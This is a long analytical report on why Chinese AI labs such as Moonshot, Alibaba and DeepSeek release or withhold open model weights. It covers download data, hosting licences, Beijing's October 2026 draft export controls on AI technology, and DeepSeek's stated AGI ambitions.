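Alibaba rents out computing power, and anyone who adopts a free Qwen model needs computers to run it. Joe Tsai, its chairman, has said open source benefits Alibaba because it increases demand for AI and therefore for the computing power to train and run models. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and its AI-related revenue at least doubled.

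Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this growth to developers who build on free Qwen models. The figures don't show whether they are right, because Alibaba's cloud also sells closed models and demand for AI was rising everywhere.

A developer can just as easily download Qwen and run it on Amazon's servers, and Alibaba then earns nothing. This may be why in August 2026 Alibaba began to require separate licences from large hosts. Tsai has also said that companies struggle to make money from open source if they only develop models, but can do so if they sell cloud services too. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but Moonshot's efforts to charge hosts suggest that the problem is real.

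### Lowering rivals' prices

When a good model is free to download, any hosting company can offer it for little more than the cost of running it. That limits what other companies can charge for a similar model. A lab with few sales can therefore hurt a rival that depends on sales. Thorbecke asks how OpenAI can justify its $852 billion valuation when Chinese companies give away models that are nearly as good.

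Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, discussed whether to release models in two interviews that Kotasthane and colleagues quote. In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were closed, he said it would probably be irrational to release a leading model. He expected companies that had fallen behind to release models that would otherwise have no value, in order to cause disruption. In August 2025, a month after releasing Kimi K2, he called Moonshot's openness a mix of conviction and strategy. He said releasing the weights wouldn't improve the base model but would let others build on it. For example, a start-up could turn K2 into a specialised legal assistant.

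Low prices don't prove that a lab set out to hurt anyone. In May 2024, DeepSeek's cheap V2 model set off a price war among China's largest technology companies. Liang said he hadn't expected this and had simply priced the model slightly above cost.

A lab can also undercut its rivals without releasing weights. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens through Moonshot's own API, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, while the closed Qwen4-Max costs less than half as much for output. But Alibaba can later raise the price of Qwen4-Max. If Moonshot raised the price of K3.1 Pro, customers could switch to another company that hosts the model, so releasing weights puts more lasting pressure on rivals' prices.

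### Keeping up with open competitors at home

DeepSeek's success with R1 put pressure on every other Chinese lab. Tsai said Alibaba's AI team cancelled its holiday plans and slept in the office until it had a competitive model. Chinese companies had registered 820 language models with the country's internet regulator by early 2026.

In a market this crowded, a lab can hardly sell a closed model that is slightly worse than a free one, so it loses little by releasing the model openly. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* similarly argues that an open model attracts attention more easily than a closed one nobody wants to pay for.

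Labs also learn from each other's releases. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, compares the labs to members of a study group and says they share because they can't win with closed models. If he is right, a lab might release its weights while it is behind and stop once it is ahead.

### Does openness win users?

Most of these motives depend on people adopting the models. The broadest evidence of adoption comes from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. Lambert and Brand counted every request for a model's files as a download, including requests by automated programs. Up to July 2025, they used monthly figures from Hugging Face and removed unexplained spikes. After that, they recorded the totals daily.

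| Total downloads of models from | By March 2025 | By March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

Chinese models overtook US ones in late July 2025. (The regional figures for March 2026 add up to about 2.04 billion. Lambert and Brand also give a total of more than 3 billion and don't explain the difference.)

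Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are models that other people made by adapting an existing one. Developers can name the parent model on a derivative's page. The count included derivatives with more than five downloads and left out copies that someone had only repackaged to run on a home computer. Chinese models were the parents of 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026.

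Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the 1,150 million downloads of Chinese models. All the other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, less than a third of the US total.

Qwen's small models are especially popular. In February 2026, people downloaded six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer about as often as all the models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. By late May, the smallest Qwen3 model had 108 million downloads, while the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had 3.8 million. The small model had been out ten months longer, but that can't explain most of the difference. Alibaba can therefore withhold its largest models and lose very few downloads.

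Lambert and Brand compare models of different sizes by dividing each model's downloads by those of the tenth most popular model of similar size, the same number of days after release. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored about 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek's V3.2 never reached 1. So China's lead doesn't seem to come from a general preference for Chinese models, and a US company can win users quickly when it releases a good model.

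#### What downloads miss

The download count can understate or overstate how much a model is used. A cloud company might download a model once and serve it to a million people, while a software firm's automated tests might download the same small model hundreds of times a day without putting it to any real use. The count also leaves out ModelScope, the Chinese site, and doesn't measure revenue.

Lambert and Brand looked at how much text people process with open models on OpenRouter. Among the ten most-used open models each month, the share of text handled by Chinese models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

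The two measures can give very different results for a single model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash handled 27.2% of the open-model text on OpenRouter within about a month of its release, but it didn't have many downloads. Lambert and Brand still found the same overall trend in downloads and OpenRouter use.

#### Who uses the models in science?

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) examines which models researchers choose. Dunivin searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models, then used a trained classifier to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. The classifier was about 89% accurate in tests. He found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models.

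Papers that use a single family of models are the most informative about which models researchers prefer, because a study that compares many models will include popular ones anyway. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these papers used an open-weight family, including 22% that used Qwen. Another 44% used OpenAI's GPT models, down from 81% in 2023.

Much of the growth came from researchers in China. The table shows Dunivin's estimates for single-family papers in 2026, adjusted for other differences between the two groups.

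| Type of model used | Papers with authors at Chinese institutions | Papers with no observed link to China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight | 37.1% | 9.2% |
| Other open-weight | 15.0% | 18.5% |

Researchers outside China make substantial use of Chinese open models, but much less than global download counts suggest. When they use an open-weight model, they are still more likely to choose a non-Chinese one.

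Jin and colleagues found that researchers in China and the US engage with Chinese open models at similar rates, which seems to conflict with this. But they counted any mention in a title or abstract, and included papers that compare several models. A US team that tests Qwen against GPT would be counted even if it never chose Qwen for its own work.

Jin and colleagues also found that US patents hardly ever mention Chinese models. Companies may be using the models and choosing not to disclose it, so patents probably understate commercial use.

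#### Did US restrictions cause the turn to openness?

Jin and colleagues also asked whether developers in China became more interested in open models when the US restricted chip exports. They counted how often people copied ("forked") software projects on GitHub in the weeks around four US policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. Weekly copies of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project in the group they associate with China, and by 0.012 in the US group. The difference, 0.131, is about one extra copy per project every eight weeks.

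They describe this as an association, and there are good reasons to go no further:

- They inferred each user's region from the time of day, and assigned everything before 6 p.m. to China. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's public records are, this covers the whole European working day and the morning in New York.
- Other events may have raised interest at the same time. DeepSeek released V3 within weeks of the December 2024 restrictions, for instance.
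- Copying a project shows that a developer is interested in it, not why a company published it.

The study is therefore compatible with the idea that restrictions encouraged openness, but it can't show why Alibaba or Moonshot released any particular model.

#### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026, the US start-up Cursor revealed that it had built its coding model Composer 2 partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thorbecke notes that the announcement confirmed long-running speculation. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion the previous November.

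This was a success for Moonshot, because Cursor, a leading US company, had chosen Moonshot's model over the alternatives and spent its own money improving it. It was also a warning, because Moonshot's licences didn't yet have a hosting condition, and Cursor could sell a product based on Moonshot's work without the public learning of the connection until later.

### Why keep a model closed?

Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs about $200 million. A company that gives the model away has to recover that money in another way.

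Chinese labs also have much less money to spend than their US rivals. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap has since narrowed for a few labs. DeepSeek now has outside investors, and Moonshot raised more than $3.5 billion in July, according to TMTPost.

Stock-market listings like those of Z.ai and MiniMax add to the pressure, because shareholders expect revenue. Thorbecke sees this as one reason for labs to charge for their best models. But Z.ai's share price jumped after the company revealed GLM-5, so an open model can please shareholders too.

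ChinaTalk notes that Chinese labs face little direct competition from Western providers at home, so a lab that keeps a model closed there competes mainly with other Chinese labs.

#### When other companies earn the money

The central problem with giving models away, according to TMTPost, is that the revenue goes to whoever owns the server that runs the model. Together AI, for example, can sell access to Kimi K3 without having paid to train it.

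Moonshot has responded by trying to charge hosts, using the hosting condition it added with K3. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. TMTPost, citing three unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot has been in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from the model.

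Such deals are hard to agree on. If a company pays Amazon tens of millions of dollars for a bundle of cloud services, somebody has to decide how much of that counts as revenue from Kimi. Moonshot also needs to verify the usage figures, while Amazon has to protect its customers' data.

MiniMax has a similar licence for M3. Its $20 million threshold applies to the revenue of the product that uses the model, according to TMTPost, and smaller businesses have to display the model's name and notify MiniMax.

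Z.ai still releases models under the plain MIT licence. TMTPost attributes this to how Z.ai makes money. The company earned 86.5% of its revenue from its API and developer platform in the first half of 2026, and it expects people who try its free models to become paying customers. But Moonshot also gets more than 70% of its revenue from its API, so this can't be the whole explanation. Moonshot's shortage of computing power may also matter, since a lab that needs other companies to host its models has more reason to ask them for a share.

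### When does a release pay?

Suppose, using invented figures, that running a model costs a lab half of what customers pay. If the lab releases the weights, outside hosts win 40% of the demand, but the release also brings the lab new business, such as cloud customers or companies that pay for custom models.

| | Model no better than free rivals | Model near the frontier | Model near the frontier, lab short of chips |
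|---|---|---|---|
| Customer demand | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lab's sales if it withholds the weights | 100 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Lab's sales if it releases them | 60 | 600 | 600 |
| Profit lost from API sales | 20 | 200 | 0 |
| Profit gained from adoption | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Net effect of release | +10 | −110 | +90 |

A release pays when the profit from adoption is greater than

share of sales lost × profit margin × sales if withheld.

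With an adoption gain of 90, the lab breaks even on releasing the model at sales of 90 / (0.4 × 0.5) = 450. Above that, it earns more by withholding the model.

Near the frontier, the lab in the example does better by keeping its model closed. Sales rise tenfold because customers who need the best model have no free alternative. The gain from adoption only triples, since many developers would have been satisfied with a weaker model and few can run such a large one. The tripling is an assumption, and if the gain from adoption rose above 200, the lab should release the frontier model too.

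The last column is different because the lab can serve only 600 of the 1,000 that customers want to spend. Outside hosts take the other 400, which the lab couldn't have earned anyway.

A lab can also improve its result by taking a share of the hosts' revenue. In the middle column, the hosts' revenue is 400. If they pay the lab 30% of that, or 120, its loss of 110 becomes a gain of 10. Moonshot therefore has a strong reason to pursue such deals even if they are hard to enforce.

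The example fits Moonshot fairly well. Its model is near the frontier, it has recently turned customers away, and it has no popular range of small models to attract users.

Qwen4-Max is a less obvious case. When it came out, customers could already download K3.1 Pro, so Alibaba probably can't charge much more for Qwen4-Max by keeping it closed. But Alibaba had little to gain from making it open. Its small models already bring in most of its users, it has promised small Qwen4 models as well, and it can serve the large one from its own data centres.

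### Two views from April 2026

When Alibaba and Z.ai withheld several models in spring 2026, ChinaTalk and Thorbecke drew nearly opposite conclusions.

ChinaTalk argued that Chinese labs were closing their models because they needed money. Releasing open models had won them attention in 2025 but not the money to buy chips, and the state had offered little help. Even an outstanding open model from DeepSeek wouldn't change the other labs' finances. ChinaTalk expected companies to keep releasing open models, but mostly ones slightly behind the best in China.

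Thorbecke accepted that the labs were under financial pressure, but thought giving up openness could hurt them more. Labs had improved quickly by building on each other's work, and free models had made them popular in poorer countries and in Silicon Valley. She cited a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who estimated that among the start-ups that pitch to the firm and use open models, about 80% use Chinese ones. She expected labs to mix open and closed releases rather than abandon openness.

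Events since then have favoured Thorbecke's forecast. DeepSeek, Moonshot and, for one generation, Alibaba all released their largest models, although ChinaTalk's argument implied that they had little reason to. But the new licences show that ChinaTalk was right about the need for money. They let labs charge some users without closing their models completely, which neither article considered.

They also disagree about how much a large user base is worth. Meta's Llama models handled 37.4% of the open-model text on OpenRouter in January 2025. By August they had dropped out of the monthly top ten, although Meta had released Llama 4 in April for anyone to download. Users who leave that quickly would probably also leave a Chinese lab that stopped releasing good models, as Thorbecke fears. But if a lab can lose its users within months even while it releases open models, it has less reason to give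 up API revenue to win them.

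## What does the Chinese government want from open models?

Chinese labs can release weights only while their government allows it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Beijing could stop a release by law or by other means, so officials evidently didn't see DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models suit the government's plans for industry and foreign policy, and its leaders praise them in public. But they stress control just as much, and in October 2026 the government proposed limits on what the labs may send abroad.

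### Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai and set out four views on how countries should develop AI. In the first, on openness and common benefit, he said countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The second was about being aware of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. He ended by calling for better safeguards against losing control of the technology.

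Webster thinks some observers read too much into the line about open source when they took it to mean that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk. The phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 state plan for AI, written before large language models existed, where it referred to sharing software and research in general. Chinese leaders also routinely pair development with security, and China's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, commits the state to giving the two equal weight.

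The Commerce Ministry cited the same two goals in October to explain its draft export controls. Its statement, which ITHome reproduced, listed keeping AI secure and controllable first and encouraging open source second. The order may mean little, since a ministry announcing restrictions would naturally start with the reasons for them.

### Influence abroad

At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is headquartered in the city and is meant to help developing countries catch up in AI. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) compares it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade earlier. The paper argues that in both cases Beijing created an institution for poorer countries before Washington offered them an alternative. The bank provides loans,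 while the new organisation mainly provides access to models.

Cheung and Wang quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". But anyone can download Qwen, so a government can use it without joining the organisation or accepting a Chinese standard. Membership has to offer more than access to models, and the Commerce Ministry has now promised members easier access to technology under its draft controls.

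Chinese officials also point to how widely people use the models. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) reports the industry ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads worldwide. That is almost nine times Lambert and Brand's count up to March, which covered only the main language models on Hugging Face. Singapore's national AI programme built its model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen, which may be a clearer sign of influence than download counts.

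Openness also gives Beijing an argument in its disputes with Washington. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The Commerce Ministry replied the next day, in a statement carried by Xinhua (2026), that companies everywhere use distillation, that China's open models are available to US companies too, and that US developers' own reports show they have distilled Chinese models heavily. It called the accusation a double standard. The comparison is inexact because a lab that publishes its weights under the MIT licence has agreed to let others learn from them, while US labs restrict distillation in their terms of use. The ministry says those terms are unfair.

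Publishing weights also puts them outside US export controls. A US rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but exempted weights that anyone could already download. The US government withdrew the rule that May, before it took effect, and Cheung and Wang say that nothing has replaced it.

### Industry at home

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, is the fullest account of how open models might help Chinese industry. It describes two cycles. In the digital one, free models attract developers, who adapt and improve them, and the better models attract more developers. In the physical one, factories, warehouses and robots that use cheap models produce data about real work, and companies use this data to build better models.

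According to People's Daily, for example, the display maker BOE combined Chinese open models with data from its own production lines to build a system that spots microscopic defects in display panels, plans repairs and works with the machines to carry them out. An American lab might have a stronger general model but lack comparable data on how display panels fail.

The government supports this kind of use. Its 2017 plan called for AI in manufacturing, health care, transport, public administration and the military. The "AI+" plan of August 2025 made widespread adoption the main goal of AI policy. The government also treats data as a factor of production, alongside land, labour and capital, and lets companies record it as an asset on their balance sheets.

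A weak point in Luong's second cycle is that a factory running a downloaded model on its own computers keeps its data to itself. BOE gets a better system, but the lab that made the original model learns nothing unless BOE shares that data. The cycle could therefore strengthen Chinese manufacturing without helping DeepSeek or Alibaba train their next model. Foreign manufacturers can download the same models, so China's advantage would have to come from having more factories and using AI in them sooner.

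Cheung and Wang add a security motive. Government offices, banks and the military can run a model offline on secret data if they have its weights, and nobody can cut off their access. That explains why Beijing wants Chinese organisations to have the weights of Chinese models, but not why Beijing lets everyone else have them, since a lab could deliver the files privately to a ministry.

Their argument about chips explains public release better. When a lab publishes its weights, every Chinese chipmaker can adapt its hardware and software to the model, as Huawei and Moore Threads did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This matters because Chinese labs have little computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much as the United States, and that this put it about two years behind.

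### How much money is behind it?

There is no reliable total for what the Chinese state spends on open models, and the best-known figures are for investment by companies. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion by China's main cloud providers. Bank of America put Chinese investment at $98 billion. On these figures, the US companies spent between 3.5 and 9 times as much as China.

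The state aid that Luong describes goes mostly to running and using AI. The provinces of Gansu and Guizhou and the region of Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half. A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses

100,000 kW × 8,760 hours = 876 million kWh.

At an assumed price of 0.4 yuan per kWh, the electricity bill would be about 350 million yuan, and a 50% discount would save about 175 million yuan, or $26 million. That saving is useful to a cloud company, but it is only about an eighth of the $200 million that Kotasthane and colleagues estimate it costs to train a frontier open-weight model.

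The government also subsidises customers who pay for models through an API or buy a licence. Neither subsidy depends on whether the developer publishes its weights. ByteDance could benefit from cheap electricity and subsidised API customers while keeping Doubao closed. A customer who downloads a free model has no API bill to subsidise. Beijing mostly gives openness in particular permission and praise, along with some diplomatic support. This is consistent with ChinaTalk's complaint in April 2026 that the state had done little to solve the labs' money problems.

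### Has Beijing made up its mind?

Two analyses published four days apart in August 2026 reached different conclusions about where Chinese policy was going. Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, thought Beijing was settling on "tiered governance", under which the rules for releasing a model depend on how sensitive it is. Webster thought the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and security.

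Cheung and Wang rely mainly on a discussion among legal scholars, hosted in May by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers there, which the table below compares with the later draft. Another scholar, Huang Li, has called for a ban on publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make components of chemical or biological weapons. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, was explaining the idea of tiers to the public. The Commerce Ministry had also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by then to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

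Webster doubts that officials in Beijing worry much about dissidents using open models to organise. The strongest models need hardware that costs millions of dollars, developers build some political censorship into the weights, and anyone trying to reach a large audience in China would have to use platforms that check users' identities. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese targets were more likely to make Beijing act, but saw no sign in August that it had reached that point.

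An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because the United States has better models and few others can run such large ones at a scale that would threaten China. The engineer underrates the risk from smaller groups, which can rent hardware or use a smaller model. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

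The October draft looks a good deal like Chen's proposal, except in its treatment of frontier models.

| Technology | Chen's proposal, May 2026 | Draft export controls, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Developers file information with the regulator | No new controls |
| Frontier | Export controls and a security assessment | Export licence, with an automatic one promised for open-source releases |
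| Central to national security | No open release, or only a very limited one | Export ban |

Cheung and Wang were therefore right about the form the rules would take. But an automatic licence is much weaker than a security assessment, and the ministry could tighten it later without changing the tiers. Webster's question about the balance remains open for frontier models, which matter most here.

### Announcement No. 48

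On 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48. Only one of its two measures is in force so far.

The first is a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a Beijing law firm, counts 23 AI technologies among the 40, of which six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence. The rest are in medicine and solar power. The ministry took comments until 15 November.

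The second is a duty to register, which began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the new catalogue takes effect. A company must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports already under way. The duty covers selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, putting its Chinese owner under foreign control, and anything else the ministry specifies. The ministry learns what is leaving the country, but registration isn't a licence. ChinaTalk (2026) found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a duty, and thinks Beijing is collecting information before it decides what to restrict.

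#### What counts as an export

The draft applies to technology that leaves China, so whether the controls cover a model depends on what its developer does with it. The table shows how the ministry says it would treat a model in the restricted category once the catalogue is final.

| What happens to the model | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The developer sells access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
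| The developer puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Outside the controls |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| A foreign customer gets the weights and runs them | Export, with a licence |
| The developer publishes the weights for everyone | Automatic licence promised |
| Someone passes on weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

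An ordinary export licence takes much longer to get than an automatic one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) explains the ordinary procedure. The exporter first applies for permission to negotiate, and the authorities have 30 working days to decide. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence itself, which takes up to 15 more working days. The two steps can take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations. With an automatic licence, the ministry says, a company could essentially export as soon as it reported.

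Under the draft, Moonshot might wait more than two months for permission to give the weights of a new frontier model to one foreign bank, but it could release them to the whole world almost at once. For an undecided lab, the draft would make an open release more attractive relative to selling the weights privately, though selling access through an API would be easier than either.

#### Three tests for a frontier model

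The draft would require a licence to export the "core technology" of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture and methods for making training and use more efficient.

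Accounts of the size test differ. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says it covers models that have at least 2 trillion parameters and were also trained on "important data", meaning data that could harm national security or public safety if it leaked. ChinaTalk, Jincheng Tongda & Neal, and another law firm's analysis, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), treat the data as a separate matter, so a large enough model would need a licence whatever its training data. Their reading is probably right, because the draft has an exception for models that use very little important data, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal say that this exception doesn't free a model from the other tests.

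The computing test currently catches no Chinese model that outsiders know of. By Epoch AI's estimates, which ChinaTalk cites, the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The rule of thumb from the first section gives a similar picture for Kimi K3.1 Pro. With 104 billion active parameters, the model would reach 10²⁶ FLOP only if it had been trained on

10²⁶ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

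or 160 trillion. Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3-Max. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, and Moonshot used a lot of it for K3.1 Pro, so this isn't proof. But the gap is wide. Luong lists one American model that is well over the line, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

The size test is much easier to meet. K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over it, as are Kimi K3 and both versions of Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is under it. ChinaTalk suggests the test exists because a mixture-of-experts model can be very capable without much training compute. It also notes that developers choose how many parameters to use, so a lab could stop at 1.9 trillion to avoid the rule. That would limit a company like Alibaba, which said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion.

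The third test is the vaguest. It refers to rankings by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency "or others". The draft doesn't name any rankings, and rankings disagree. K3.1 Pro came 13th on Agent Arena, outside the top ten, while Kimi K3 came first for website design. V4 Pro could therefore need a licence despite being under the other two limits, if enough people use it or it does well on one specialised test.

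#### Is a first release an export?

The controls would not cover technology already made public through an open-source release or an academic paper. So anyone can now pass on the weights of K3.1 Pro, whatever its size. The exemption doesn't obviously cover Moonshot's training code or the version of the model with stronger hacking skills, which the company has not made public.

It is harder to tell how the rules would apply when a lab first publishes a model. The ministry's promise of automatic licences for open-source releases implies that such a release is an export, since otherwise it wouldn't need a licence. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a summary in the state newspaper Global Times, says a company could go ahead with these exports once it has registered. But the ministry hasn't published the conditions. It could, for instance, approve every complete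 application, or refuse automatic licences to models it considers dangerous.

It is also unclear whether the duty already in force covers open releases. Its text covers technology that a company licenses for use abroad, and an MIT licence lets foreigners use a model. But the text doesn't mention open releases, and it more obviously applies to things like a contract with one foreign buyer. ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

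The best evidence comes from the companies. MiniMax said on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of "some recently released and upcoming models", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. At least one lab, then, registered open models before releasing them. Yuyuan Tantian had reported the evening before that both MiniMax and DeepSeek had completed the procedures.

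The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called this an approval. But etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) reproduces the Chinese text, which says only that the companies had registered and completed the open-source release and overseas licensing. The difference matters because a company that needs approval can be refused. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) adds that the report didn't identify the models.

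Neither company was known to have a model with 2 trillion parameters at the time. They may have registered because of the top-ten test, because they planned a larger model, or to be safe. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the duty began.

Papers raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The draft counts architecture and training methods as core technology, and its exemption covers papers already published. A lab describing a new frontier model in detail might have to ask whether its technical report is an export. The ministry's list of cases for automatic licences mentions open-source technology but not papers.

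#### Is the rule final?

Comments closed on 15 November 2026, and as of early December there was no sign of a final catalogue. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, says the scope will be decided after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer was still calling the announcement a consultation draft on 3 December.

These dates may make the articles seem more current than they are, because law firms can publish articles weeks after writing them. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's article is dated 17 November but relies on documents published by 17 October. Still, none of the firms reports a final version. Until there is one, labs have to register but don't need the new licences, and the promised automatic licences don't exist.

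The final text may differ from the draft. Lawyers quoted by etnet say the ministry has already changed the technical limits for some AI items after companies commented on an earlier version. Official praise for open models has continued. On 27 November, People's Daily celebrated the release of K3.1 Pro, which would need a licence under the draft if it were still private.

### Less hacking ability before release

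The clearest change in the labs' behaviour that autumn concerned hacking. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive skills and better defensive ones. Tencent removed some hacking functions from Hy4 before releasing it. In August, Z.ai had instead reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model's weights.

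Only Moonshot has given figures for the effect of its restrictions. On the company's hacking test, they cut K3.1 Pro's score from 90.5% to 81.0%, which doubled the share of tasks it failed. But The Indian Express reports that K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, so attackers who switch to the new model will still get a more capable one.

The draft controls give labs a strong reason to do this. They would ban the export of AI that can generate and disguise malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems, and require a licence for AI that helps find software flaws. The automatic licences are for restricted technology, not banned technology, so a company that wants to keep publishing its weights has to keep its models out of the banned category.

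No available source shows that the government ordered the changes. Ding and Anderson describe "signals", including the draft and the state planning agency's announcement in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards, but they don't report an instruction to any lab.

The timing doesn't show whether the government prompted Moonshot to filter K3.1 Pro's training data. Moonshot launched the model a week after the draft appeared. It could hardly have filtered the data, trained the model and compared it with an unrestricted version in that time, so it must have decided earlier. But officials had been preparing the draft since the first half of the year and had consulted leading companies, so Moonshot may have known what to expect. A ministry could also have made a private request, which would leave no public trace.

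The labs also had their own reasons. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would soon be good enough at hacking, and later at biology, to do real harm. US labs were restricting their most capable hacking models. A Chinese lab that wants foreign customers also has little to gain from a reputation for helping criminals.

Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max is even harder to attribute to the government. The model would meet the size test, but so would K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released while the same registration duty was in force. If officials objected to Qwen4-Max, it must have been for a reason other than size.

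## Are Chinese companies and the Chinese government trying to reach AGI first?

The founders of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot and the chief executive of Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The Chinese government talks mostly about putting AI to use in factories, schools and hospitals. There is little evidence that these executives or the government believe, as developers in a true race would, that the first to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage. Speeches, budgets, hiring plans and chip supplies are all evidence on this question, whether or not a lab publishes its weights.

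### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng has named AGI as DeepSeek's goal for years. In the July 2024 interview where he explained his reasons for open source, he told the journalist Lily Yu that "our destination is AGI". He said this was why DeepSeek designed its own model architecture when most Chinese companies were copying Meta's Llama. He also said that Chinese AI couldn't follow others forever.

He said much more at a meeting with investors in May 2026. A transcript spread on Chinese social media that July. 李 and 温 (2026) report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that a DeepSeek investor confirmed it to their newspaper, National Business Daily. DeepSeek has not confirmed it, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026). The news site Huxiu, which published the full text, warns that speech-recognition software produced the transcript, so names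 and figures may be wrong.

The main points of Liang's leaked remarks are probably genuine. A month before the leak, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang had repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Liang put a second funding round on hold after expressing frustration that his remarks had become public.

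According to the transcript, DeepSeek works only on what Liang calls the main line of AGI. It doesn't develop video or 3D generators, and it treats its consumer and business products as by-products. He describes the route to AGI as a staircase:

1. Chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step before answering. This was the step for 2025.
2. Agents, the step for 2026.
3. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it works, as an employee does.
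4. A "singularity", at which the model can do everything people can do, including developing its own successor.
5. Robots that can do housework and look after the elderly.

This is a high bar for AGI. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang thought Chinese models might be good enough to replace foreign ones within the year, but said this still wouldn't be AGI.

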